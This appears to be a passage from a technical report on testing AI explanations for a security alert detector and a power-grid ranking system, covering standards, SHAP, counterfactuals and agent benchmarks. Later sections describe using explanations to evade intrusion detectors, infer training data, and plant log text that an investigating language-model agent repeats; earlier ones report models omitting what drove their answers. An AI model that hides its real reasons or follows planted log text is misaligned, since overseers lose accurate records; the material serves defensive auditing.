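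*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) concerns a simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct aircraft. The agents show their plans in a form modelled on the strips that controllers use, and the evidence for EXP-17 comes from people assessing how well the agents plan. An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is sensible, but the agent's actions may not be based on it. The simulation's logs could help by showing whether the agent went on to follow its plan.

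### Where the aviation rules stand

None of EASA's objectives is binding yet. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for turning them into rules, names Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

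EASA's first proposal sets general specifications, and a second will connect them to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March, but by 10 September EASA had neither responded to them nor issued the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation.

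In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and keep traceable records. The proposal would also bar systems from learning while in operation. This would make explanations easier to check, because an investigator would examine the same model that was running at the time.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. EASA's concept paper accepts that neural networks may never be fully transparent and relies partly on added explanation methods. The pilots' position avoids the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but it could also exclude a neural network that detects hazards better than any system people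 can understand.

EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more AI techniques and covers systems that operate with a remote human or none. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft keeps the distinction between the two kinds of explainability.

### International and telecoms standards

Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC also address transparency and explainability, but they don't set levels. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. The grid operator could use it as a checklist when deciding what to request from System A's supplier. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for explaining AI systems and matches them to the objectives of different stakeholders. It could help the supplier choose a suitable method, but that choice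 wouldn't prove that alert 412's explanation is right.

The European telecoms standards body ETSI has a specification on the "explicability and transparency of AI processing", TS 104 224 (2025), which grew out of a 2023 report. It covers documents about a system's purpose and data, as well as evidence collected while the system runs.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, treats AI mainly as something to manage. Its specification TS 28.105 covers how a network's management software handles the training, testing and use of machine-learning models. A related study, TR 28.908, includes explainability as one aspect of trustworthy machine learning. Both documents help a telecoms company that runs models from several suppliers and wants them to report in the same way. Conformance shows that a model's reports can reach the management software, but an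 engineer may still not understand why the model reduced a mast's power.

### What a pass would prove

Suppose System B has a "why" button that, for line 14, displays "This line carries a heavy load." But the line would have ranked far lower if the care home had been on the register. How would an assessor judge that explanation under each approach?

| | Was information supplied? | Was it accurate? | Could people use it? |
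|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (draft) | Yes, this is what the levels check | The definition requires honesty, but the levels include no measurement | Not tested on users |
| EASA's concept paper | Yes | Required by EXP-17, with no method given | Required by EXP-11 and EXP-12, with no threshold |
| ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254 | They help a company decide what to supply | No pass mark | No pass mark |
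| ETSI and 3GPP | Their main concern | No pass mark for explanations | No pass mark for explanations |

Under IEEE 7001, System B has the function, so it could easily get level 3 for users. An assessor who knew the answer was misleading could object that it wasn't honest, but wouldn't learn this by checking that the button works. EASA's EXP-17 at least obliges the supplier to show that the explanation is valid. The supplier could test this by changing the register or by asking engineers if the explanation sounds reasonable, and that choice would determine whether the test catches the misleading answer.

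EASA is clearly ahead on usefulness. Under its suggested way of meeting EXP-12, an explanation is relevant only if the person can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. In a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. That question would apply well to an engineer with two minutes to check 62 lines. But EASA sets no figure for how many engineers must judge correctly, so the grid operator would still need something like requirement A3.

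### What levels miss

Averaging IEEE 7001 levels, which run from 0 to 5, across groups gives a meaningless number. Suppose one supplier's system reaches level 4 for certifiers, investigators and lawyers but only level 1 for users and the public. Another reaches level 3 for every group except the public, where it reaches level 2. Both average 2.8, but the first system gives the engineer only a manual on the night of the shortfall.

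The levels also don't specify how quickly or how often a function must work. A "why" function counts as present even if it takes ten minutes to answer or works for 60 lines out of 62.

A higher level of transparency can even do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and they acknowledge that transparency can conflict with security and privacy. A company that assumes level 4 is better than level 3 may add features that make its engineers less safe.

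The scale is also out of date in places. In 2021, a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art. A supplier can now add this function to almost any system by connecting a language model. The answers will be fluent whether or not the model has access to what produced the decision, and checking them is still hard.

Levels are still useful for buying systems. The grid operator can ask five suppliers for their level in each group and see which keep no log of reasons. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing systems that learn is especially worthwhile when it exposes gaps, and a supplier that has to write "0" next to "accident investigators" has disclosed an important gap.

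IEEE 7001 is also meant as an umbrella standard, with more precise versions for particular sectors to follow. A version for power grids could require that reasons appear with the ranking, that changing a cited fact changes the result, and that engineers reject more wrong rankings when they can see the reasons. An assessor can confirm in an afternoon that a "why" button exists, but testing these three requirements would take weeks and need engineers who are not on shift.

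## How explanations are produced and how their accuracy is tested

A supplier can generate the explanations for System B's "why" button in four ways. It can build the ranking from rules that people can read, calculate how much each input contributed, find a change that would have altered the ranking, or have a language model write the reasons. The same options apply to System A's alerts.

### Models simple enough to read

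A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a verdict, so anyone can follow an event through it and see exactly why the model flagged it. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, trained a nine-node tree to spot traffic from infected computers in a public dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious connections a model catches and the share of benign ones it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. The tree scored 83.6%, compared with 86.4% for a model that combined many trees and was far too large to read.

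The tree fits on half a page and scored only 2.8 points lower than the larger model, but both relied on when a connection started. The tree checked whether the start time fell before a certain date, and the larger model also used start times. Both had therefore partly learned when the dataset's creators recorded their attacks. When Nadeem and colleagues moved one benign connection back four weeks, the larger model's output changed from 65% malicious to 94% benign. The models also relied on the source port, a number that the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily.

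Without those two inputs, the larger model scored 74.4% and the tree 58.1%. The real gap was about 16 points, and the tree was not much better than guessing. The test used one dataset and one small tree, so a better simple model may exist. Still, if the grid operator compares System A with a readable detector, it should first remove such shortcuts from both models.

### Feature attribution

The best-known way to calculate each input's share of the model's output is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the rise in the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on it:

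$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that excludes input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is the rise in the score when input $i$ is added to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before $i$. An input's share is therefore its average contribution over all orderings.

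Take a simplified System A that looks for two signals and raises an alarm at 0.50 instead of 0.90. Signal 1 is a run of failed logins, and signal 2 is an unfamiliar address. The score is 0.10 with neither signal, 0.40 with signal 1 alone, 0.20 with signal 2 alone and 0.90 with both. With two inputs there are only two orderings, and the shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.50$$

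$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 - 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 - 0.40) = 0.30$$

The shares sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up shares, only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

Neither signal alone raises the alarm, because 0.40 and 0.20 are both below 0.50. The shares do not show this. A different detector could have exactly the same shares and behave differently:

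| | Neither | Signal 1 only | Signal 2 only | Both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified System A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.30 |
| Another detector | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.30 |

Suppose the analyst learns that the unfamiliar address is the technician's new phone. Without the address, System A's score is 0.40, so there would have been no alert. The analyst might instead subtract that signal's share from the score, get 0.60, and wrongly conclude that the alert still stands, although the same subtraction gives the right result for the other detector.

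*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that such shares include the effects of combinations of inputs, so users may think the model judged each input separately. One remedy, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) discusses, is to give combinations their own values. For System A, the values would be 0.30 for the failed logins, 0.10 for the address and 0.40 for the two together. This is clearer, but a detector with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, too many for an analyst to read.

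The formula also requires a score for an event "without" an input, although most models need a value for every input. The developers might replace the address with one drawn from all past traffic, or only from past events that also had failed logins. The two choices give the same shares only if the inputs are independent, but failed logins and unfamiliar addresses often occur together. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and they want anyone who publishes attributions to state the assumptions too.

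An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs, or about 550 billion scores for 39 inputs. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed one such method on two detectors, both built from many decision trees. Explaining 5,000 events took 1.5 seconds for one detector and 701 seconds for the other. Even the slower time works out to 0.14 seconds per event, well within the two seconds that requirement A1 allows. Explaining all of System A's million daily events at that rate would take 39 hours, so the company should explain only the alerts.

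LIME, the other common method, creates slightly altered copies of an event, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Nadeem and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on 140 connections and found a 25.5% disagreement rate between the two methods' top three inputs. For one false alarm, SHAP gave great weight to the connection's state, while LIME gave it very little. Both calculations can be correct, because the two methods define an input's contribution differently. An analyst who sees only one explanation would have no reason to suspect that the other method disagrees.

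### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For the simplified System A, it might read, "With a familiar address, the score would have been 0.40 and there would have been no alert." With this explanation, the analyst who has the technician's new phone number immediately gets the right answer. The care home's manager could also use a counterfactual explanation, such as "If our register had listed a care home on line 14, the line would have ranked 40th."

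Software usually finds counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. Someone has to decide what counts as small, since there is no natural way to compare two fewer failed logins with a different address. The change also has to make sense to the reader of the explanation. Moving the start time back four weeks would have cancelled one of Nadeem and colleagues' false alarms. Knowing this was valuable to the developers, but it would puzzle the person who made the connection.

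Often, any of several changes would alter the output. In System A, removing either signal cancels the alert, so a screen that shows only the address could lead the analyst to ignore the failed logins. Nadeem and colleagues also cite a result showing that methods designed to give steady counterfactuals will, for some inputs, suggest a change that does not alter the output. The supplier can catch this by running each suggested change through the model before displaying it.

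Even a correct counterfactual describes only the model's behavior. For example, the model might have raised no alert if an intruder had logged in from a familiar address, even though the intrusion would still have happened.

### Text written by a language model

Language models can turn a calculated explanation into sentences. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does this with SHAP values for energy systems. The sentences are easier to read than a table of SHAP values, but they repeat any errors in those values, and the language model can add its own.

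In other systems, the language model itself makes the decision, after writing its reasons. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write three to five bullet points about an alert before rating its risk. They treat those points as the audit trail.

Suppose System A's supplier adds an AI agent that investigates alerts by searching the company's logs, then drafts a note for the analyst. Ordinary software can record what the agent searched for and what came back, and this record is direct evidence of what the agent did. The note is only the language model's description of that work, although the two may look alike on the screen.

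### Four ways to test an explanation

The table applies four tests to alert 412, for which System A cited two failed logins and a login from an unfamiliar address.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited inputs | Deletes the three records and rescores the event | The score depended on these records | Whether each record mattered, and whether other records mattered as well |
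| Repeat with small changes | Alters the login time by a minute and explains the alert again | The explanation is not an accident of one exact input | Whether the explanation is right |
| Use a model with known reasons | Trains a copy to react to a planted address, then checks that the explanation cites it | The method can find a reason of that kind | Whether it finds the subtler reasons in the real model |
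| Check the logs | Looks up each cited record | The records exist and match the description | Whether the model used them |

**Removal.** Sarpong and Commey describe a finer version of the removal test called infidelity. The tester removes different groups of inputs, compares the drop in the score that the explanation predicts with the actual drop, and averages the squared differences. In the two-signal example, the shares predict a drop of 0.80 when both signals go, which is exactly right. They predict 0.50 for the failed logins alone, but the actual drop is 0.70. For the address alone they predict 0.30, and the actual drop is 0.50. The infidelity over these three removals is

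$$\frac{0^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.20^2}{3} \approx 0.027$$

Requirement A2, with its 95% threshold, removes all the cited records together and would miss both errors.

Removal can also create impossible traffic, such as a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest one. A model's score for such traffic is weak evidence of how it treats real traffic. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters by running LIME on three kinds of detector and four datasets, first in its standard form and then with altered copies that had to obey the rules of network traffic.

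In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME named the same top inputs on every run. With realistic copies, the average overlap in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. (Two lists of five inputs have an overlap of 0.67 if they share four inputs and 0.43 if they share three.) El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the correlation between how highly LIME ranked an input and how much replacing that input changed the score. This correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. They altered the sampling and the rule-checking together, so the study can't show which made the difference. It does show that a supplier could report perfect repeatability for an explanation method largely because of how it generated the test data.

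Another way to avoid the problem of impossible traffic is to delete the highest-ranked inputs from the training data, train a new model and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletions. Incomplete events no longer differ from the data the model was trained on, but the new model is not the one that raised alert 412.

**Stability.** For the repetition test, the tester should accept only changes that leave the model's behaviour almost the same. Tolay kept a change only if the verdict stayed the same and the model's confidence that the event was an attack changed by no more than 0.05. The detector with the best overall detection results changed its top inputs more than a rival did, so the company may have to choose between better detection and more stable explanations.

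Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) report much worse results in *Position*, a paper on malware detection, where several established methods for explaining whole models scored zero for stability. An analyst who asks twice about the same file and gets two different answers has good reason to ignore both. A high stability score proves less than a low one, because System A's explanations would be perfectly stable if it attached "unusual activity" to every alert.

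Explanation methods can be tested on models whose reasons are already known. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted patterns in images that forced a model to misclassify them, then checked whether the explanations pointed to the patterns. Other researchers erased everything a trained network had learned by resetting it to random values, but some explanation methods still produced pictures that followed the input. A method that fails either test is a poor choice for System A, even if it does well on real alerts.

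**Log checks** take the least effort, because software can run them on every alert. They have to compare the explanation's claim with the content of the log record, not just confirm that the record exists, because the university SOC's agent had a real alert to cite for its false malware report.

### When the choice of comparison decides the result

A fall in the score after removal is hard to interpret without a comparison, because almost any damage to a model changes its output. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much the interpretation can depend on that comparison.

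Insider-threat detectors look for staff who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving. Angdembay trained language models on simulated workplace logs, with each worker's day written as a short text. The models learned from workers with no recorded misuse, so a day that a model predicted badly got a high anomaly score. To explain the scores, Angdembay used a second network that broke the detector's internal activity into recurring patterns, called features, and then selected five that were more active on days of misuse.

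Problems appeared before Angdembay removed anything. The score partly reflected who the worker was, because the text included details such as their place in the organisation. When Angdembay scored only the workers' behaviour, the chance that a worker's day of misuse outscored one of their own normal days rose from about 68% to 85%. The selected features also depended on which other workers Angdembay compared the insiders with. In one dataset, the five original features were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse set aside for testing, and all 14 came from two people's records. If such a system flagged a technician, its explanation might therefore describe someone else's conduct.

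Angdembay then removed the features inside the model. The model's predictions of behaviour got worse, so the model depended on them. But compared with removing five other active features, the effect was no larger on days of misuse than on normal days, so the features were not specific to insider threats.

The main experiment used a stricter control, a change to the model's internal activity that was as similar as possible to the removal but left the selected features in place. The features' effect is the damage from the removal minus the damage from the control. If the removal worsens the predictions by 5 points and the control worsens them by 1, the features seem to account for 4 points. If the control worsens them by 5 points, the measured effect is zero, and if it worsens them by 7, the effect is negative.

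Which control is "most similar" depends on how the auditor measures similarity. One standard measure counts changes in all neurons equally, and another counts each change relative to the neuron's typical activity. Angdembay calculated the "tipping radius", which is how far an auditor would have to move from a standard measure to erase the effect. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, this radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures. Moving that far removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it.

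Random adjustments of the same size usually left the effect largely intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the weakness, and an honest auditor is unlikely to choose the damaging measure by accident. Angdembay used the results to find that measure. In most of the main runs, switching between the two standard measures changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The main danger is someone who tries many measures and reports the one that gives the answer they want. The evidence is strongest for general-purpose language models reading logs. On the detectors trained to find insiders, the effect was often too small to measure.

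Angdembay recommends choosing the measure before the test and reporting the tipping radius. The grid operator can apply the same rule to A2. Before anyone sees a result, the operator's contract should state what replaces a deleted record and which random deletions the tester will use for comparison.

### What 6,235 investigations show about evidence

A company can examine how an AI agent that investigates alerts gathered its evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this called ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded company logs through a working security search system. The agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

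Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. All five used the language model GPT-4.1. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The recorded searches help explain why. One type of agent, which uses each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one returned something. Finding no records is weak evidence of safety if the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. The alerts with empty searches might also have been the hardest, so the difference does not prove that empty searches caused the mistakes. But 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five agents, so the evidence was usually available.

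Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions during its review but overturned 79 correct ones. Another corrected 25 and overturned 132. The first agent made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted the records it already had. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. Four of the five had found fewer records before dismissals.

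A log check would miss much of this, because a note that reads "no related activity found" may accurately describe the search. An investigation that cites no records also has no citations to check.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges the dispute, with stronger evidence required to dismiss an alert. Using the same language model, the system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other agents. The 3.1% is probably optimistic because the researchers tested the system on the alerts that had inspired its design. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two kinds of scanning. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may miss fewer attacks. Even so, such a large improvement with the same model suggests that the handling of evidence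 was a major part of the problem.

### Why written reasoning is not a reliable record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a transcript of how the model decided only if everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the prompt can also affect the answer directly.

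Suppose the prompt for alert 412 includes an old comment that alerts of this type are "usually noise". The agent might dismiss the alert because of that comment but write only that the technician was on call. Every sentence in the note could be true, yet the note would omit the reason for the dismissal. Training a model to produce correct answers or convincing text does not force it to mention everything that influenced it.

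Such omissions appear to be common, but their frequency varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged a planted hint that had changed their answer ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) found this problem when it used other language models as the readers.

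This limits what Zhao and colleagues' bullet points can prove. To create the training data, a language model wrote a long justification for each alert's classification, and software kept the steps that seemed to influence the result most. A model trained on this data may well produce relevant evidence, which helps an analyst. But it could still arrive at its rating without using the bullet points, so they are not enough for an audit.

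The company can test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes altering the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the note gives the rota as the reason for dismissing alert 412, the tester removes the technician from the rota and runs the agent again. If the agent still dismisses the alert, the rota was not decisive. If it escalates the alert, the rota mattered, though the old comment may have mattered too.

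### What a requirement should demand instead

That test is possible only if the company still has the rota as it stood at 02:41 and the version of the agent that was running. Otherwise, once a colleague corrects the rota and the supplier updates the agent, nobody can repeat the decision. The company should therefore require the material someone else would need to check the decision, not just a written explanation.

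For each decision, that means keeping the exact inputs, including copies of anything that changes, such as the rota or System B's register. It also means recording the versions of the model, prompt, threshold and explanation method. An update can change the reasons without changing any prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that different kinds of model can make identical predictions with different attributions.

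An agent's searches need the same treatment. ALERT-BENCH keeps each query, its settings and its results, and distinguishes a search that failed from one that worked but found nothing. Without that distinction, an investigator can't tell whether "no related activity found" means that the search had no matches or that the query was rejected. Each factual statement in the agent's note should also link to the record that supports it.

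For System A, the company could add three requirements:

> **A4.** For every alert, System A shall keep the inputs and version details needed to reproduce its score. **A5.** For every investigation, System A shall record each search, its settings and its result or error, in a log that allows additions but no changes. **A6.** Every factual statement in an investigation note shall link to a record in that log.

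To check A4, a tester could draw 200 old alerts at random and recalculate their scores. If all 200 match, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of alerts would fail, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.049$. Recalculation would not work for the agent's notes, because a language model may word its answer differently each time. The company has to keep the original note and run the agent several times to test a stated reason.

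An agent could satisfy A5 and A6 with one badly chosen search, because complete records do not make an investigation thorough. The company could therefore adopt a rule from Tsegai and colleagues' design, under which the agent may dismiss an alert only if it has found positive evidence of a harmless cause or searched widely enough to justify closing the alert. This rule would send more alerts to the analysts, and someone would have to define "widely enough" for each type of alert.

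The records also take up storage and contain details of staff activity, so the company has to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them beyond any legal minimum. This burden is small for System B because it produces only a few rankings a year.

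## What explanations reveal to attackers

System A's explanations would help an intruder as much as an investigator. If alert 412 cites an unfamiliar address, an analyst knows what to check, but an intruder who reads the alert also learns to use a familiar address next time. A counterfactual explanation would even show the intruder which change to make. Intruders adapt to what they learn, whereas a disease doesn't change when a hospital explains how it reads a scan. Nadeem and colleagues therefore count adversaries as an audience for explanations, alongside a model's users and designers.

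An attacker who obtains an explanation may learn which signals the detector depends on, or something about its data and design. One who can alter an explanation may be able to make a bad decision look well founded. Published attacks often assume more access than a real intruder would have.

### Which signals a detector depends on

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) measures how much explanations help someone get past an intrusion detector. The detector was a neural network trained on a public dataset of traffic from a laboratory network. It used six properties of each of the first ten packets in a connection and had precision and recall above 99.9%.

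The researchers then ran SHAP on 100 malicious connections to find the inputs that mattered most. On 100 other malicious connections, they changed only the top-ranked input, one header field in one packet, and the detector classified 94 of them as benign. Random changes had the same effect on 54 of the original 100. The two figures come from different connections, but a 40-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

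Mangiacapre and colleagues computed the SHAP values from the detector itself and could see its verdict after every change. An outsider normally has much less information. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), a literature survey, notes that attackers typically get only a detector's verdicts and don't know its scores or inputs. System A sends its verdicts to the SOC, so an intruder might not even see those. The 94% is therefore closer to what a dishonest employee of the supplier could achieve.

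Hiding the model's internals does not remove the risk. *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (Okada et al., 2025) reports high evasion rates against several detectors without access to their internals, and includes a trial of the method in a real network. An attacker may not need the company's explanations either. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies, points out that an attacker can build a substitute model from the target's predictions and explain the substitute instead.

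### What explanations leak about data and design

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For System A, this could reveal which past intrusions the company had recorded, including some it never made public.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih et al., 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. It measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 images that were not used in training. Guessing would identify 0.1%. On a dataset of traffic signs, an attacker could identify about 29% of the training images from SHAP explanations and 22% from LIME explanations. After the researchers adjusted the methods' settings, both figures fell below 0.3%.

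Across all the methods, such changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the average loss of usefulness was at most 3.3%. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly, and a vague explanation can also change very little. For some methods they also added random noise, which could make it harder for System A to pass requirement A2, the test of whether its explanations are accurate.

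The attack assumed that the attacker could submit images and get the full explanation for each, knew the model's architecture, and had similar images, some of them from the training set. It still beat earlier attacks without those training images. However, its success depended heavily on which images the attacker practised on. On one dataset, SHAP explanations revealed 5% of the training images when the attacker practised with other images from a different source, but only 0.4% when they came from the same source. The attack may therefore have partly detected where an image came from. An intruder would also need access to the SOC's screens to see System A's explanations, which are log records rather than lists of numbers.

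An explanation can also reveal the event it explains, even if that event was never in the training data. Suppose a simple detector adds 0.02 to the score for each failed login, and the average user has one. If a leaked report gives failed logins a share of 0.10, anyone who knows those two figures can work out how many there were:

$$1 + \frac{0.10}{0.02} = 6$$

Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values allow this exact recovery for linear models. For more complex models, the recovered values are usually approximate. An attacker wouldn't need to calculate anything for System A, because a leaked explanation of alert 412 includes the log records themselves.

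Explanations can also make a model easier to copy. In an older experiment by Milli and colleagues, which the survey covers, a copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy after ten queries that returned detailed explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. An intruder with a good copy of System A could test attacks in private. But the experiment assumed a service that answers anyone's queries with the model's gradients, the exact rates at which its output changes with each input. The SOC has no reason to offer that.

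### Explanations that make a bad decision look sound

Early attacks targeted calculated explanations. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker could dictate the explanation of an image by making changes too small to see. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also lists tampering with the training data or the model itself. When a language model writes the explanation, the attacker can manipulate the text.

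Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation by a language model. Of the 40 answers each person saw, 30 were wrong. The participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason. In about 65% of cases the reason was the explanation, and average trust was then almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling them apart, giving wrong answers an average of 4.47 and right answers 5.76. The most persuasive explanations tended to sound like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

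The study assumed that the attacker could control how the explanation was written, for example by changing the model's instructions or intercepting its text before it reached the screen. Few outsiders could do that to System A. The participants were members of the public rating their trust, whereas analysts know their network and can open the logs. Right and wrong answers came with explanations in the same styles, so the study shows that people had trouble telling them apart but does not measure how much trust the persuasive style added.

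A more realistic route is through the logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that outsiders choose some of the text in them, such as the names of files they request. If a language model reads the logs, an intruder can feed it text without breaking into the explanation software. Suppose an intruder plants text suggesting that the activity is routine maintenance, and System A's investigating agent repeats this in its note. The note would still satisfy requirement A6, because it would link to a real log record containing those words. The agent's notes should therefore mark any text that an outsider could have written.

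The supplier or the company may also have a reason to manipulate explanations. Nadeem and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", a company's use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. If System B tended to disconnect districts that rarely complain, its supplier could add an explanation that mentions only the load on each line. The supplier would not need to break into the system, because it already controls the software.

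### The argument against secrecy

Many security specialists distrust secrecy, the obvious way to keep explanations from attackers. In 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security wanted regulators to keep reports of telephone network outages secret because it feared the reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map". Schneier (2004) objected in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

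Mangiacapre and colleagues' detector supports this view. In the field that let attacks through, most benign traffic had the same default value, which never appeared in the malicious traffic. The detector had probably learned how the laboratory had set up its machines. The same explanation that could help an attacker exploit this fault could help a developer correct it. Keeping the explanation secret would have left the fault in place, and random changes already got 54% of the attacks through.

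Suppliers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* notes. When System A's supplier refuses to disclose something on security grounds, the company should ask which attack the disclosure would make easier. If the supplier can't name one, it may be protecting a trade secret.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, concluded that the security specialists' slogan "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong. According to the summary in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, Swire argued that secrecy achieves little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

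By that test, secrecy protects only some facts about System A. If the supplier sells the detector widely, an attacker can get a copy and probe it in private, so hiding the general method achieves little. On the company's own network, each probe may raise an alert, so local details, such as the current threshold or which substations System A covers badly, are worth keeping from outsiders. These details may still leak, and intruders learn from experience, so the company must be able to change the threshold and improve the coverage. The developers and independent testers need to see everything because they can correct faults.

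An outsider can hardly probe System B, since it runs only a few times a year. Secrecy should therefore work well, but Swire's test doesn't account for how secrecy harms the people who need the information, such as the engineers who judge the ranking and the care home's manager, who could have corrected the register.

An attacker would learn very little from a published rule that priority sites lose power last. A business that reads the rule might falsely register as a priority site, but the company can prevent this by checking new entries. A map of every priority site and the load on each line is more dangerous because it would show an attacker where damage would do the most harm. Customers don't need that map to check their own entry.

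### Requirements and their costs

The company can resolve much of the conflict by giving each group different details:

| Reader | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and independent testers | Full attributions and training records, on a separate test system | Full logs and register, on a separate test system |
| Operators | The cited log records for alerts they handle | The ranking, its reasons and the age of the register |
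| Affected people | A plain reason, once the company has confirmed who they are | A plain reason and their own register entry |
| General public | A notice that the company monitors its network | The rules for ranking lines |

For System A, this leads to four more requirements:

> **A7.** System A shall show each reader only the details the company has approved for that reader's role. **A8.** System A shall record who opens or exports each explanation. **A9.** When an analyst suspends an account, the company shall give the account holder the reasons once the case closes, and within 30 days at the latest. **A10.** Access to explanations shall not raise the share of staged attacks that escape detection by more than five percentage points.

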